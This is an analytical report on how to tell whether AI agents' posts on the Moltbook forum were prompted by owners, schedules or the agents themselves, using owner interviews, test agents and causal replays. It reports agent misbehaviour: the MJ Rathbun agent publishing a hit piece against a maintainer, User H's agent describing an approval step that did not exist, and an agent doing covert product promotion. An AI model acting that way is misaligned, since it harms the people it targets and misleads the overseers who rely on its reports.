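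The differences were also smallest in the communities about consciousness and philosophy, where the average gap was about 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations, compared with about 0.30 to 0.33 in the technology and confessional communities. The researchers think this is because philosophical subjects call for abstract, analytical language, which is already close to the agents' default style. Style therefore helps least with posts about consciousness and philosophy, the ones readers most wanted to explain.

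Even a perfect AI-text detector could not show whether an owner prompted a post. Suppose an owner tells his agent, "Write a manifesto in which AI agents declare independence", and the agent publishes the result. The detector would correctly label the manifesto as AI text, because the model chose the words. But the owner's instruction, which explains both the subject and the decision to post, isn't in the text. An agent that chose the same subject itself during a heartbeat run could have published the same manifesto word for word, and the detector would have to give both the same score.

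## What owners say about their agents' posts

A manifesto doesn't show that an owner typed "Write a manifesto," but a researcher can ask the owner. Often there is no other way to find out, because the owner's chat is private and the agent's configuration files are on a private machine and, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents* (2026), can't be read from Moltbook. Owners can usually say what they set up and why, but they are less reliable about what prompted a particular post, partly because many weren't there when it went up.

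### Eleven owners and how the researchers chose them

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 people who ran agents on Moltbook. They mainly wanted to know why a minority of agents keep producing varied posts while most become repetitive, but the interviews also contain a good deal about who prompted the posts.

The researchers started with 181,946 accounts and kept the 30,076 that had made at least ten posts or comments at fairly regular intervals without long silences. They then ranked agents on two measures: how much an agent's texts differed from one another within a week, and how much they differed from the most similar texts by other agents. They picked 50 agents near the top of the ranking and 50 from the middle, all with owners they could identify on X. They contacted owners between July and August and offered $30 for taking part.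 They did six interviews by video, four by email and one by both. All 11 owners were men, eight had a background in technology, and each had set up his agent himself.

The rule about regular intervals, which Lai and colleagues intended to keep out accounts that a person operates by hand, is loose. If it had worked, we could learn very little from the interviews about owners who prompt their agents' posts. For each account, the researchers took the logarithm of every gap between posts or comments, and required the median distance of these logarithms from their own median to be at most 1.0. With natural logarithms, this means at least half of the gaps must be within a factor of 2.7 of the median gap. An account with a median gap of four hours passes if half of its gaps are between an hour and a half and eleven hours.

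An account that posts at completely random moments would usually pass too. (This calculation is not in the paper.) For such an account, the share of gaps within a factor $e^m$ of the median is

$$2^{-e^{-m}} - 2^{-e^{m}}$$

which reaches one half at $m \approx 0.77$, comfortably below the limit. The rule removed only about a fifth of the accounts that had passed the other tests, whereas Li labelled just 15.3% of classifiable accounts autonomous. So some of the 11 owners may well have prompted many of their agents' posts.

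### What owners set up and what they left open

The interviewers worked from 15 questions, adapting the order and wording to each conversation. The sixth question is the most useful for finding out what caused a post. It asked the owner to walk through the last few times the agent had posted, and then asked, "What were you doing?" People can describe particular recent posts and their own actions better than they can describe their agent's independence. Other questions covered how the owner's instructions had changed and what the owner did about posts they weren't happy with.

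All 11 owners in Lai and colleagues' study had given their agents guidance or source material. User E held long conversations with his agent about books and other subjects instead of giving it a narrow task, and described this as giving it "a library card". User C supplied theology, an invented religion and slug biology, and was surprised when the agent developed themes he had "never explicitly told it". User A started with food affordability and widened the subject to finance when the agent kept responding to the same things. User J used his agent for promotion and didn't much care what it wrote, as long as the posts earned karma (the forum's score) and nobody flagged them as spam.

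These owners mostly describe where their agents' content came from. They chose a subject, a character or some reading material and left the individual posts to the agent. They say much less about what triggered the posts. The clearest statement comes from User H, whose agent posted and replied automatically every three hours, which makes its posts scheduled. The paper quotes no owner who ordered a particular post, but Lai and colleagues were studying variety and don't report how many posts were prompted by a message, a schedule or something else.

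They don't report how often owners approved or edited posts either. Moltbook keeps no record of this, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that some owners may have written posts themselves.

### A questionnaire for 53 owners

The same researchers ran an online survey between 14 August and 1 September. They listed 845 agents whose texts were more distinctive than most, invited 285 of their owners and received 53 valid responses (18.6%). Each invitation was for one agent, and every question named that agent and covered its last 30 days of activity.

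Fifty of the 53 owners had changed their agent's setup at some point, and about two-thirds made changes at least once a week. Just over half had given the agent their own material, and 45% had given it a persona. Of the 50 who answered a question about other agents, 34 thought that other agents' reactions influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. Frequent changes to the setup make it harder to attribute posts, because the agent's instructions may have changed between one post and the next.

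The survey gives some support to 10a Labs' view that owners' choices steer what agents write. Among owners who had changed something, 13 of the 33 whose agents wrote more varied texts had most recently changed the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with one of the 17 whose agents were more repetitive. But the groups are small, and Lai and colleagues made many such comparisons, which they call exploratory. They also can't separate the owner's influence from the underlying model's.

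Two of the survey's items come closest to the question of who prompted a post: how much of the agent's activity the owner personally reviewed, and whether the agent started topics without instruction. Lai and colleagues describe both items but don't report the answers. Even a clear yes to the second would only show where the content came from, not what prompted the post.

Neither sample is representative, and Lai and colleagues say they can't assess how similar their owners are to the rest. Owners who tried Moltbook for a weekend and left are missing, although they probably had most of the accounts. A representative survey could randomly sample the X handles on agents' profiles, since 97% of the accounts in the data have one. It would still miss many people. The researchers looked up 1,494 handles and found that 213 no longer led to a live account and that most of the rest could be contacted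 only by direct message.

### The agents' own answers

At the end of each interview, the researchers asked the owner to pass four fixed questions to his agent and return the answers unedited, and six owners did. In the second question, they asked the agent how its human shaped its posts, including through his instructions, feedback and material, and "what do you decide on your own?"

The agents' answers are fluent and mostly agree with what their owners say. User J's agent wrote that the strategy was fixed and that it decided how to carry it out. User K's agent listed the prohibitions in its system prompt and described code checks that silently block most of its drafts. User E's agent wrote that its owner didn't give it topics or review its posts.

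User H's agent wrote that it could not post replies on Moltbook or X without his approval, and that this approval was what made its agency possible. User H told the researchers that the system had no approval step. The agent had been posting and replying every three hours without one. If User H had returned the agent's answer without comment, nobody reading it would have known about the mistake.

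Such answers are weak evidence of what caused a post. The model answers from the text in front of it, usually its persona file, some notes and the current conversation, not from the record of the runs in question. If SOUL.md gives the owner the final decision, as User H's apparently did, the model can easily describe a procedure for this that nobody built. An agent can also lose track of where its notes came from. Zhang and colleagues found that agents presented claims from a forum as their own knowledge, so an agent could present an owner's request as its own idea. Lai and colleagues add that the answers reflect how owners configured their agents to describe the relationship.

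The question also assumes that the agent decides something by itself, and a model tends to answer in line with a question's assumptions. User E's agent wrote that it posted when something occurred to it that it wanted to articulate, "not on a schedule". But nothing can occur to the model until an event starts a run, and the agent didn't mention one.

An agent's answer is more useful as a lead than as evidence. If an agent claims that its owner must approve each post, an investigator can look for the approval step. Better still, the investigator could ask the agent to copy every line in its files that mentions posting, along with each file's name. The owner could check the result in a few minutes.

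### Comparing agents' posts with their owners' posts on X

An owner's public posts might show what he was thinking about when his agent posted. Lai and colleagues collected only profile details from X, such as the owner's biography and number of followers, and no posts. The comparison by Zerhoudi and colleagues also used profiles. Comparing an agent's posts with its owner's by date would be more informative. If an owner advertised a new product on X and his agent praised it on Moltbook five minutes later, the subject very likely came from him.

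The match would be less informative for subjects in the news, which the owner and the agent could each have come across separately. The agent can also influence the owner. User H's agent wrote that User H had read observations it flagged from Moltbook, formed a view and asked it to develop the idea, which then became public. This is also one of the agent's claims about itself. A match in subject doesn't show what triggered the post either, since the agent may have read about the product in a file during an ordinary heartbeat run.

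### The owner of MJ Rathbun

In one case from February 2026, outsiders could compare an owner's account with other evidence. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions. The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog, about 1,100 words long, that attacked him as prejudiced. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, described the exchange on 12 February, and the AI Incident Database dates it to 11 February. The post appeared on a blog rather than on Moltbook, but the question of who prompted it is the same.

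For several days nobody claimed the agent. Then its owner made an anonymous statement, and Shambaugh reprints much of it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner had set up an OpenClaw agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to create scheduled jobs to check for mentions and respond to them on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. They also told it to blog frequently about its work and to document its dealings on GitHub. Their own messages were short, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up.

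| The owner's claim | What outsiders could check | What the check showed |
|---|---|---|
| They controlled the agent | The owner posted the statement on the agent's blog | Good evidence of control |
| The agent worked with little supervision | GitHub's public record of its activity | It was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared 8 hours in |
| The persona file they published was the agent's | The agent's blog had published almost the same file | A match, apart from several missing lines at the end, but the owner could write to the blog |
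| After the attack, they only told the agent to be more professional | An earlier comment by the agent on GitHub | The comment mentions other guidance |
| They neither ordered the attack nor read it first | Nothing public | Unknown without the session log |

The second row is the most important. Shambaugh considers the activity record good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was doing the work, since no person would keep this up for 59 hours. But as Shambaugh points out in a later post, the owner could have messaged the agent at any point in those hours without leaving a trace on GitHub.

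In the fourth row, the agent's and owner's accounts differ slightly. Before the owner came forward, the agent wrote on GitHub that its operator had told it to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) on arguing. In the statement, the owner recalls saying only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the bad reaction. The owner may have given the other guidance at another time and forgotten it, or the agent may have invented it. The agent's comment also implied that it had deployed itself, so Shambaugh was right to give the comment little weight. Both accounts place the correction after the attack.

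One of the denials is also garbled. In Shambaugh's reprint, the owner says they did not instruct the agent to attack him, "did tell it what to say or how to respond", and did not review the post. The second clause is almost certainly missing a "not", and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises the whole statement as a denial. Without a log to check, the account of an owner's role can depend on a single word.

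The owner's denial, even if true, doesn't establish what prompted the post. The owner said that when the agent reported a comment or mention on GitHub, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". If the agent reported that Shambaugh had closed its proposal, received this reply, and then wrote the attack, the post would be owner-requested, even though the owner had left the subject and tone to the model and never ordered an attack.

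If no such message existed, the post was scheduled, at least under the definitions used here. The owner had told the agent to blog frequently and to document its dealings on GitHub, and the attack followed those instructions, though it was unpleasant. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that the owner did not instruct, review or approve the post. This is compatible with a standing instruction to blog. He gives 20% odds that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. To support this last possibility, he cites a Tsinghua University study as estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. The figure looks like Li's share of accounts with irregular timing, which doesn't measure impersonation.

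It is also unclear where the content came from. The persona file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", which may well have encouraged the attack. The owner could not say when these two lines were added or whether the agent had added them. Before the owner appeared, Shambaugh had suggested that the agent could have treated a rejection as an attack on its identity and retaliated without being told to. An edit history of the file, which Shambaugh had requested in his appeal to whoever ran the agent, would help show how much of the tone came from the owner.

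### Where owners' accounts go wrong

The owners who answer questions are not a random sample. Someone who spent an evening making an agent call for the end of humanity has little reason to reply to a university's message, and may since have deleted the X account. Those who reply tend to have run an agent for months and to find it interesting. Lai and colleagues told several owners that their agents had stood out as distinctive. This may have helped to recruit them, but it also showed them what the interviewers hoped to hear about.

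Even careful owners can't remember what prompted every post. The median agent on the list from which the researchers drew their survey sample made 43 posts and comments a week, or more than 180 in the 30 days the questions covered. Owners will remember the funny and embarrassing ones, and may describe the rest based on how they think their system works. For User H that was accurate, but an owner who has forgotten a scheduled job will honestly describe its posts as the agent's own idea.

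Owners may have reasons to overstate or understate their part in a post. If people admire it, the owner may credit their own clever setup, or deny any involvement because a spontaneous agent is more impressive. If the post does harm, denying involvement is also safer. Shambaugh notes that MJ Rathbun's owner had a reason to play down their involvement, but also that an owner might exaggerate an agent's autonomy for attention. User J's agent told the researchers about "stealth evangelism" for his project, in which it raises a problem and mentions the product only when another agent asks. An owner promoting a product this way would lose something by admitting publicly that the agent's enthusiasm was planned. The interviews were anonymous, which probably made it easier to be frank.

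Finally, an owner may never have seen the post. He can say what he told the agent beforehand, but he can only guess why it wrote this text on this day. He may also sincerely deny that anyone asked for the post if he only installed the forum's skill and didn't know that it gave his agent a standing instruction to visit.

### Three questions about one post

A question like "Did your agent post this by itself?" makes most of these problems worse. An owner whose agent posted during a heartbeat run could answer yes, and so could one who had typed "Post about whatever you want" a minute earlier. It would be better to show the owner one post, with its date and time, and ask three narrower questions.

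1. What started the run in which the agent made this post: a schedule, a message from you, something that happened online, or you or a script using the account key? How do you know?
2. Before this post, what had you told the agent about posting, in chat or in a file? Please copy the words and give the date of each.
3. Which parts of the subject and wording came from you, including through files or reading material, and when did you first read the post?

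The first question is only about what triggered the post. Asking "How do you know?" helps distinguish an owner who remembers sending a message from one who is describing their settings. "I don't know" should be an acceptable answer. An owner who still has the session log can copy the opening message of the run.

The second question identifies requests that the trigger doesn't show, such as a message on Monday that leads to a post in a heartbeat run on Wednesday. It also gives enough information to tell an owner nudge from a standing instruction. The third question covers the content source, and the date the owner first read the post shows whether he could have approved or edited it.

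MJ Rathbun's owner answered the second question quite fully, though nobody had asked it in this form, and partly answered the third. The owner doesn't answer the first in the passages that Shambaugh reprints. It would have been more useful than the rest of the statement to know whether the owner sent the agent any message between the closing of its proposal and the publication of the attack, although only the log could confirm the answer.

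Researchers surveying owners should ask about several randomly chosen posts by each agent, including any famous one, without hinting at which one matters. An owner who gives the same answer for every post is probably describing their general setup. Owners should also prove that they control the agent. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to own MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and then publish the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Moltbook owners could do the same, but that would prove only that they control the account now, not that they are telling the truth about a post from January.

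## Test agents and replays with known instructions

Researchers who run the agents themselves can write every instruction, so they don't need to ask an owner what the agent was told. They can change one instruction and compare the posts. They can also repeat a past run with part of its input removed to see whether the post would have appeared anyway.

### Thirteen agents on the live forum

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A scheduled job woke each agent about every 20 minutes with a one-line prompt to check its Moltbook heartbeat and take part. All 13 had the same HEARTBEAT.md, a seven-step checklist for every session. It required the agent to read 25 new posts and comment on three of them. Writing its own post was optional, under a step headed "Post (if inspired)".

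The control agent had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents differed from it in SOUL.md, four in the model, and four in AGENTS.md, the file that holds an agent's operating rules. Because the job started the runs, practically all the posts were scheduled. The experiment can therefore show what shapes the content of scheduled posts, but it has no owner-requested posts for comparison.

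The persona file had the largest effect.

| Agent | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | 9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |

The agents followed their files almost to the letter. Oracle's file told it never to ask questions and to prefer one sentence to a paragraph, and it used no question marks and averaged nine words. Contrarian's file told it to play devil's advocate. This supports 10a Labs' view that owners' files steer what agents write, at least when the files are this blunt. It is less informative about subtle influence, because the measures mostly count the things that the files ordered. (The disagreement measure also counts "but" and "however",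 so it partly picks up ordinary contrast.)

The choice of model also affected length. With identical files, the average ranged from 96 words for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 to 216 for Claude Opus 4.7. Comparisons with the control are less secure because the prompt's wording changed along with the model. The scheduled prompt told the control to take part according to its SOUL.md personality, but told these four agents only to take part.

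Wilson and colleagues ran one agent per setup and report no significance tests, so it's hard to tell a real effect from unusual behavior by a single agent. The agents also weren't independent. In a thread the paper reprints, the GPT agent and the Claude Sonnet agent answer each other, so one test agent's output became another's input.

### What "take initiative" changed

Wilson and colleagues added a section on Moltbook to the end of AGENTS.md for the four agents with different operating rules. Maverick and Drifter got full autonomy, in ten lines that told them to post freely, start threads and not wait for human input, and that ended with "Take initiative". Sentinel and Ghost got cautious rules, which told them not to post unless they were sure that the post was necessary, accurate and safe. Maverick and Sentinel kept their memory between sessions, while Drifter and Ghost had to treat every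 session as a fresh start.

| Agent | Rules | Memory | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Communities used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | Take initiative | Kept | 89 | 18.6 | 8 |
| Drifter | Take initiative | None | 66 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Be cautious | Kept | 85 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Ghost | Be cautious | None | 93 | 5.3 | 11 |

The autonomy rules had no steady effect on any of these measures, since Maverick and Drifter never both differed from Sentinel and Ghost in the same direction. Maverick asked far more questions than the others, but Drifter, which had the same autonomy rules, asked about as many as the cautious agents. Ghost used more communities than any other agent in the study, although its rules told it to stay out when in doubt.

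Wilson and colleagues suggest that autonomy combined with memory made Maverick inquisitive, and that Ghost ranged widely because it had no memory in which to form habits. Both explanations are possible, but each rests on one agent.

The most direct measure of initiative would be how often each agent chose to post when the checklist made posting optional. Wilson and colleagues collected each agent's post and comment counts but don't report them, so the study doesn't show whether "take initiative" led to more posts.

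It also doesn't test the vague instruction to "take initiative", because the added rules name Moltbook. To test that, researchers could set up agents without the Moltbook skill, add "take initiative" to half of their persona files, and count how many agents in each half join a forum.

The control agent's behavior also hints at which instructions take effect. Its default AGENTS.md listed public posts among the things to ask the owner about first, but the agent still took part in eight communities. This was presumably because the scheduled prompt and the checklist contained instructions to take part, which an agent could reasonably read as permission.

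### Thirteen accounts with a known schedule

Li had no accounts like these, whose trigger researchers know. Anyone with their post times could calculate each account's coefficient of variation (CoV) and check how many Li's method would label autonomous. Wilson and colleagues did not do this.

The result would be interesting because even a deliberate schedule turned out to be irregular. Running every 20 minutes for seven days would give 504 runs, but each agent had only about 400. Some sessions hit limits on the server or the forum, and the researchers restarted these by hand, occasionally at a different frequency. Other sessions ran but produced nothing visible, for example because the agent failed Moltbook's puzzle.

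The 13 accounts could show only how often the method mistakes a scheduled agent for a prompted one. Measuring how often it makes the opposite mistake would require a second group of agents whose owners message them at will, and ideally a third group with both a schedule and occasional messages.

### An owner's message at five strengths

MissClaw, Zhang and colleagues' closed replica of Moltbook, allows tighter control than the live forum. Each run starts with a fresh community and posts the researchers chose, and they reset the site between runs. In one test, they varied a single message from the owner and measured whether the agent saved false claims from the forum to its long-term memory.

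| Owner's message at the end of the session | Runs in which the agent saved the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A passing hint to jot down anything interesting | 27% |
| A polite request to save what it had learned | 40% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64% |
| An explicit request to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91% |

The percentages are consistent with 45 runs for each wording (five agents and nine false claims). The test measured saved notes rather than posts, but research on posts needs the same design. Only the owner's message changed, so it explains the difference, and the row without a message shows what the agents did unprompted. A casual hint was enough in about a quarter of runs, so an owner who "only mentioned it" may still have prompted the post.

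### When Moltbook changed its own instructions

Each change to Moltbook's files reached thousands of agents at once, so the changes were somewhat like a series of experiments. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the seven days before each of the six changes with the seven days after it, or the four days after for the last change.

| Date | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
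| 5 February | Visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on an account's first 24 hours | Actions on the first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per account |
| 14 February | Instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in the general community | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes public; looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
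| About 1 March | Shorter routine, with a line against posting for its own sake | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

These comparisons are the basis for their conclusion that agents obeyed hard limits at once but mostly ignored soft guidance outside the checklist. The best evidence that agents obeyed hard limits comes from the caps of 8 February, which allowed new accounts at most three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first day. Activity fell by 88%, almost entirely in comments, while first-day posts went from 3.8 to 3.6 per account. An average of 3.6 is above the limit of three, so either some accounts got around it or the study's "first day" doesn't match the forum's. The preceding week also included the forum's busiest days for comments, with 2.2 million on one of them, so part of the fall may be a return to more normal levels.

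Posts promoting cryptocurrency fell by 83%, but the instruction may have done very little, because their share of the general community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. From these figures, other posts in the community fell by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to about 7,500. The overall decline probably occurred because the week before the change included a surge of posts on 11 and 12 February.

The March change is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Zerhoudi and colleagues count it among the hard constraints and attribute the 48% fall to the line against posting for its own sake. But that line is advice that the server doesn't enforce. If it caused the fall, agents do follow soft guidance when it is in the routine they fetch. The routine's new first priority, answering activity on the agent's own posts, had no visible effect within four days. The share of threads in which the author took part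 went from 13.1% to 12.7%.

Other things could explain some of the fall in posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues split the data at 5 March, the date of the first archived copy, so some days under the new routine probably count as "before". Posting had also more than doubled after 25 February, and that surge may have been fading anyway, since the later level of 17,616 was well above the 12,176 from before it.

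The changes can show that the forum's file prompted some posts, because thousands of owners are unlikely to have changed their minds in the same week. If the new wording caused the entire fall in March, about 48% of all earlier posts would not have appeared under it, but this figure doesn't identify which ones. A better estimate would compare accounts that fetch the file against scripts that never do, such as Spinner and Illingworth's MoltbookLurker.

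### Suggested topics and the feed

The forum's file suggests subjects for posts. Li searched 226,938 posts for phrases close to three of the suggestions and found them in 5,585, or 2.46%. Phrases about life as an AI were in 1.37% of posts, requests for help with a tricky problem in 0.76%, and accounts of helping the agent's human in 0.33%. Li concludes that the file accounted for a modest fraction of the content.

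The figure depends heavily on which phrases Li searched for. For the suggestion about helping one's human, Li used wordings like "helped my human", though the broader phrase "my human" was far more common by Li's count. An agent could describe fixing its owner's spreadsheet without using any of the phrases, and a post about being "stuck on" a television series would count as a request for advice.

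Even a perfect count would cover only the posts' subjects, so 2.46% isn't the share of posts that the file prompted.

Li also found that the matching posts got more upvotes on average (38.2 against 7.7) and scored higher for naturalness (4.7 against 3.5 on a five-point scale). Upvotes from those weeks are unreliable, and the source of the naturalness scores is unclear because Li says elsewhere that the larger dataset had no model ratings.

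Agents may also take their subjects from the feed. A blogger and Nix, an OpenClaw agent he had set up, analyzed 86,823 posts from the forum's first days, using a small OpenAI model to label each one. One label was for posts about agents' sovereignty. The forum had carried a median of 724 other posts on that subject in the six hours before an agent's first post about it, compared with 728 for agents that were active at comparable times but never took it up. The blogger concluded that an agent's disposition mattered and its exposure to such posts didn't.

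That goes too far, because the numbers describe what was on the forum rather than what each agent read. An agent reads perhaps 25 posts on a visit, so two agents awake at the same time could have read quite different ones. The labels were only spot-checked, and although the blogger had an agent of his own, he didn't vary its instructions. A better way to find out whether the feed led to a post is to run the same agent again with a different feed.

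### How to replay a post

An owner's log may show that the model had a remark from the owner, a standing instruction and a feed full of posts on one subject. Any of these could explain the post, and a replay can test each one.

1. Save everything the model had when the run began: the system prompt, files, earlier messages, tool descriptions, model version and settings. It is also possible to restart just before the call that created the post, but by then the model may have written reasoning that already reflects the owner's remark.
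2. Replace Moltbook with a stand-in that returns the recorded feed and stores any post without publishing it.
3. Decide what counts as a match, such as any post, or a post on the same subject.
4. Run the agent many times with nothing changed. Models choose their words partly at random, so one run proves little.
5. Remove the owner's nudge and run the agent again as many times. Copies of the nudge in summaries and MEMORY.md have to go too.
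6. Restore the nudge and remove the standing instruction, then restore that and replace the feed.
7. Remove the likely causes together, in case any one of them would have been enough.

### A worked example with 50 runs

This example reuses the invented agent whose owner is building a seed-swapping website. This time, the owner said on Monday, "be more active on Moltbook this week", and the agent saved the remark as a note. During a heartbeat run on Wednesday, the agent read a feed full of gardeners' posts and published a post about heirloom tomatoes. The replay produces these results, which are also invented.

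| Input | Runs with any post | Runs with a post about gardening |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 41 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Without the owner's remark | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Without the Moltbook step in HEARTBEAT.md | 35 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| With the gardeners' posts swapped for others | 38 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Without the remark or the Moltbook step | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

With the remark, the agent posts in 82% of runs, and without it in 12%. The difference is 0.70, and its standard error is

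$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{50}+\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{50}}\approx 0.071$$

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 0.56 to 0.84. The remark clearly makes a post more likely.

That still isn't an answer to the question people usually ask, which is whether this post would have appeared without the remark. Picture 100 runs with the remark, of which 82 post. Without it, 12 of the 100 would have posted. If a nudge never stops an agent from posting, those 12 are among the 82, and the other 70 posted only because of the remark. The probability that the remark was necessary for the post is therefore

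$$\frac{0.82-0.12}{0.82}\approx 0.85$$

With only 50 runs in each condition, the 95% interval for this figure is about 0.69 to 0.93. The assumption about nudges could be wrong, because an agent told to be more active might write comments instead of a post. Then some of the 12 would not be among the 82, so more than 70 of the 82 would depend on the remark and the probability would exceed 0.85.

Removing the Moltbook step has a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 82% to 70%. The interval for that difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.29, so 50 runs are too few to tell whether the step mattered. The gardeners' posts hardly affect whether the agent posts, but without them it rarely writes about gardening. By the same formula, the probability that they were necessary for a gardening post is about 0.91. So the agent posted because of the owner's remark and wrote about tomatoes because of the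 feed.

In the last row of the table, none of the 50 runs posted, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $r$, the chance of 50 runs without a post is $(1-r)^{50}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.058. So the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, an agent that wakes 48 times a day would make nearly three posts a day.

A researcher would need about 1,000 runs without a post to rule out even one post a week from such an agent. OpenClaw's developers gave a figure of roughly 100,000 tokens for a heartbeat in a long session, so 1,000 runs of that size would use about 100 million tokens.

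### When either cause would have been enough

Removing one cause at a time can mislead. Suppose an owner has a daily job that tells the agent to post, and one morning also asks for a post in chat. In replays, the agent posts in 42 of 50 runs with both instructions, 40 of 50 with only the job, 40 of 50 with only the chat request, and none with neither. Removing either instruction barely changes the result, so each looks unimportant, but removing both stops the agent from posting.

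One solution is to divide the effect between the causes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much each cause contributes across every order in which the causes could be added. Adding the request first raises the rate from 0 to 0.80, and adding it after the job raises the rate from 0.80 to 0.84, so its average contribution is 0.42. The job's is the same, and together they account for the full 0.84. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of causes, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates the shares from a random sample of combinations within a fixed limit on runs.

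### Published methods and how far they have been tested

Most published methods of this kind look for the step that made an agent fail a task. They can also be used to find the step that led an agent to post, but researchers tested them on other problems.

*Causal Agent Replay* describes a run as a chain of causes and effects and defines five changes to it: resampling one of the agent's actions, forcing a particular action, forcing a particular result from a tool, editing the history, and changing the model's policy. Removing an owner's message is an edit to the history. The method reruns the agent many times from the changed point and compares the spread of outcomes. Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, so that step can be blamed for something that chance decided later. The method includes a rule to deal with this.

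There is little evidence so far that this works. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), the only validation was on two artificial models of cause and effect, with no figure for how often a replayed agent repeats its recorded action. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a difference between the original and the replay comes from the change or from the replaying. The same paper argues that researchers should measure and report this rate, and finds that none of the methods it reviews does so adequately.

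*ReplayRCA* (2026) solves part of the problem by using an environment that always returns the same result for the same action. It repeats every recorded action, checks that each result matches the original byte for byte, and only then substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. As a placebo, it also substitutes the agent's own original action in the same way and subtracts that result. For a forum post, the 50 unchanged runs are the placebo. The byte-for-byte check would work with a stand-in for Moltbook, but not with the live site, where the feed changes from minute to minute.

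The closest match to testing the effect of each feed post is *Bridge Evidence* (2026), which studies agents that search for information. The researchers delete one of the ten documents at a search step, keep everything before that step as logged, and let the agent carry on. They repeat this for every document at every step. They found that how useful a document looks on its own doesn't predict how much it helps the agent in the end. By analogy, the feed post that most resembles an agent's own post isn't necessarily the one that led to it. Testing each of 25 feed posts with 50 runs would take 1,250 runs.

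*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deleting a step because that can put an agent in a situation that would never arise in normal use, and prefers to sample the step again. In an agent's chat history, deleting the owner's remark but keeping the reply "noted" would create such a situation. But the owner's message can't be sampled again, because it doesn't come from the model. A practical compromise is to replace the exchange with a real one from another day, such as the one about the dentist.

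Other methods only read the record, which takes much less compute. *TRACE* (2026) has a language model read the whole run and work backwards from the unwanted result to the earliest piece of context that could explain it. It relies mainly on the agent's written reasoning, where the agent often names its sources. It would catch an agent that wrote "my owner asked me to post" before posting. It would probably miss a request that was saved in MEMORY.md without its source, as the forum claims in Zhang and colleagues' tests usually were.

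*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's run into user input, thoughts, tool use, observations and memory, and attributes an action to these parts. This suits forum posts well because a nudge, a feed and a saved note would belong to different parts.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides a benchmark of annotated runs for comparing such methods. In one run, the main cause of a later leak is an instruction stored in memory, much like the seed-site note that surfaced two days after the owner's message. In another, the user's request is still the cause even though a tool's output contained a planted instruction. The annotations are judgements about causes, so a method that agrees with them may still wrongly predict the result of a rerun.

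### What a replay can't recover

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey that covers these methods, warns that a text log may not be enough to restore an agent's situation because of hidden state, irreversible actions and changes to outside services. Replaying a Moltbook post from January is likely to run into four problems.

- The provider may have retired the model. A newer version from the same company may post more or less readily, and a replay with it would test a different agent. Owners who used a model they could download are better off. The agent software is less of a problem, because OpenClaw is open source and old versions can still run.
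- The feed may be gone. If the log doesn't contain it, researchers can rebuild a list of the newest posts from an archive with timestamps, apart from any that were missing from the archive. A list ranked by popularity is much harder to rebuild, since it depends on the votes at that moment.
- The memory has changed. The agent may have deleted the note that mattered, and today's MEMORY.md may include a line about the post itself. An agent that reads that it has already written about tomatoes may be less likely to do it again.
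- The replay measures what a setup tends to do, whereas the post came from one run. A probability of 0.85 means that the remark was necessary for about 85 of every 100 posts made in that situation. It can't show whether this post was one of the other 15.

The last problem is worst for famous posts, because people noticed them for being unusual. Suppose 10,000 agents each visit the forum six times a day, and one visit in 10,000 produces a post calling for a new religion. The forum then gets about six such posts a day. But if a researcher replays one of those visits 50 times, probably no run will produce such a post, with or without the owner's files. The researcher would learn that the post was rare, but almost nothing about its cause. A broader definition of a match, such as any post about religion, would help, but the researcher would then be testing what causes posts about religion in general.

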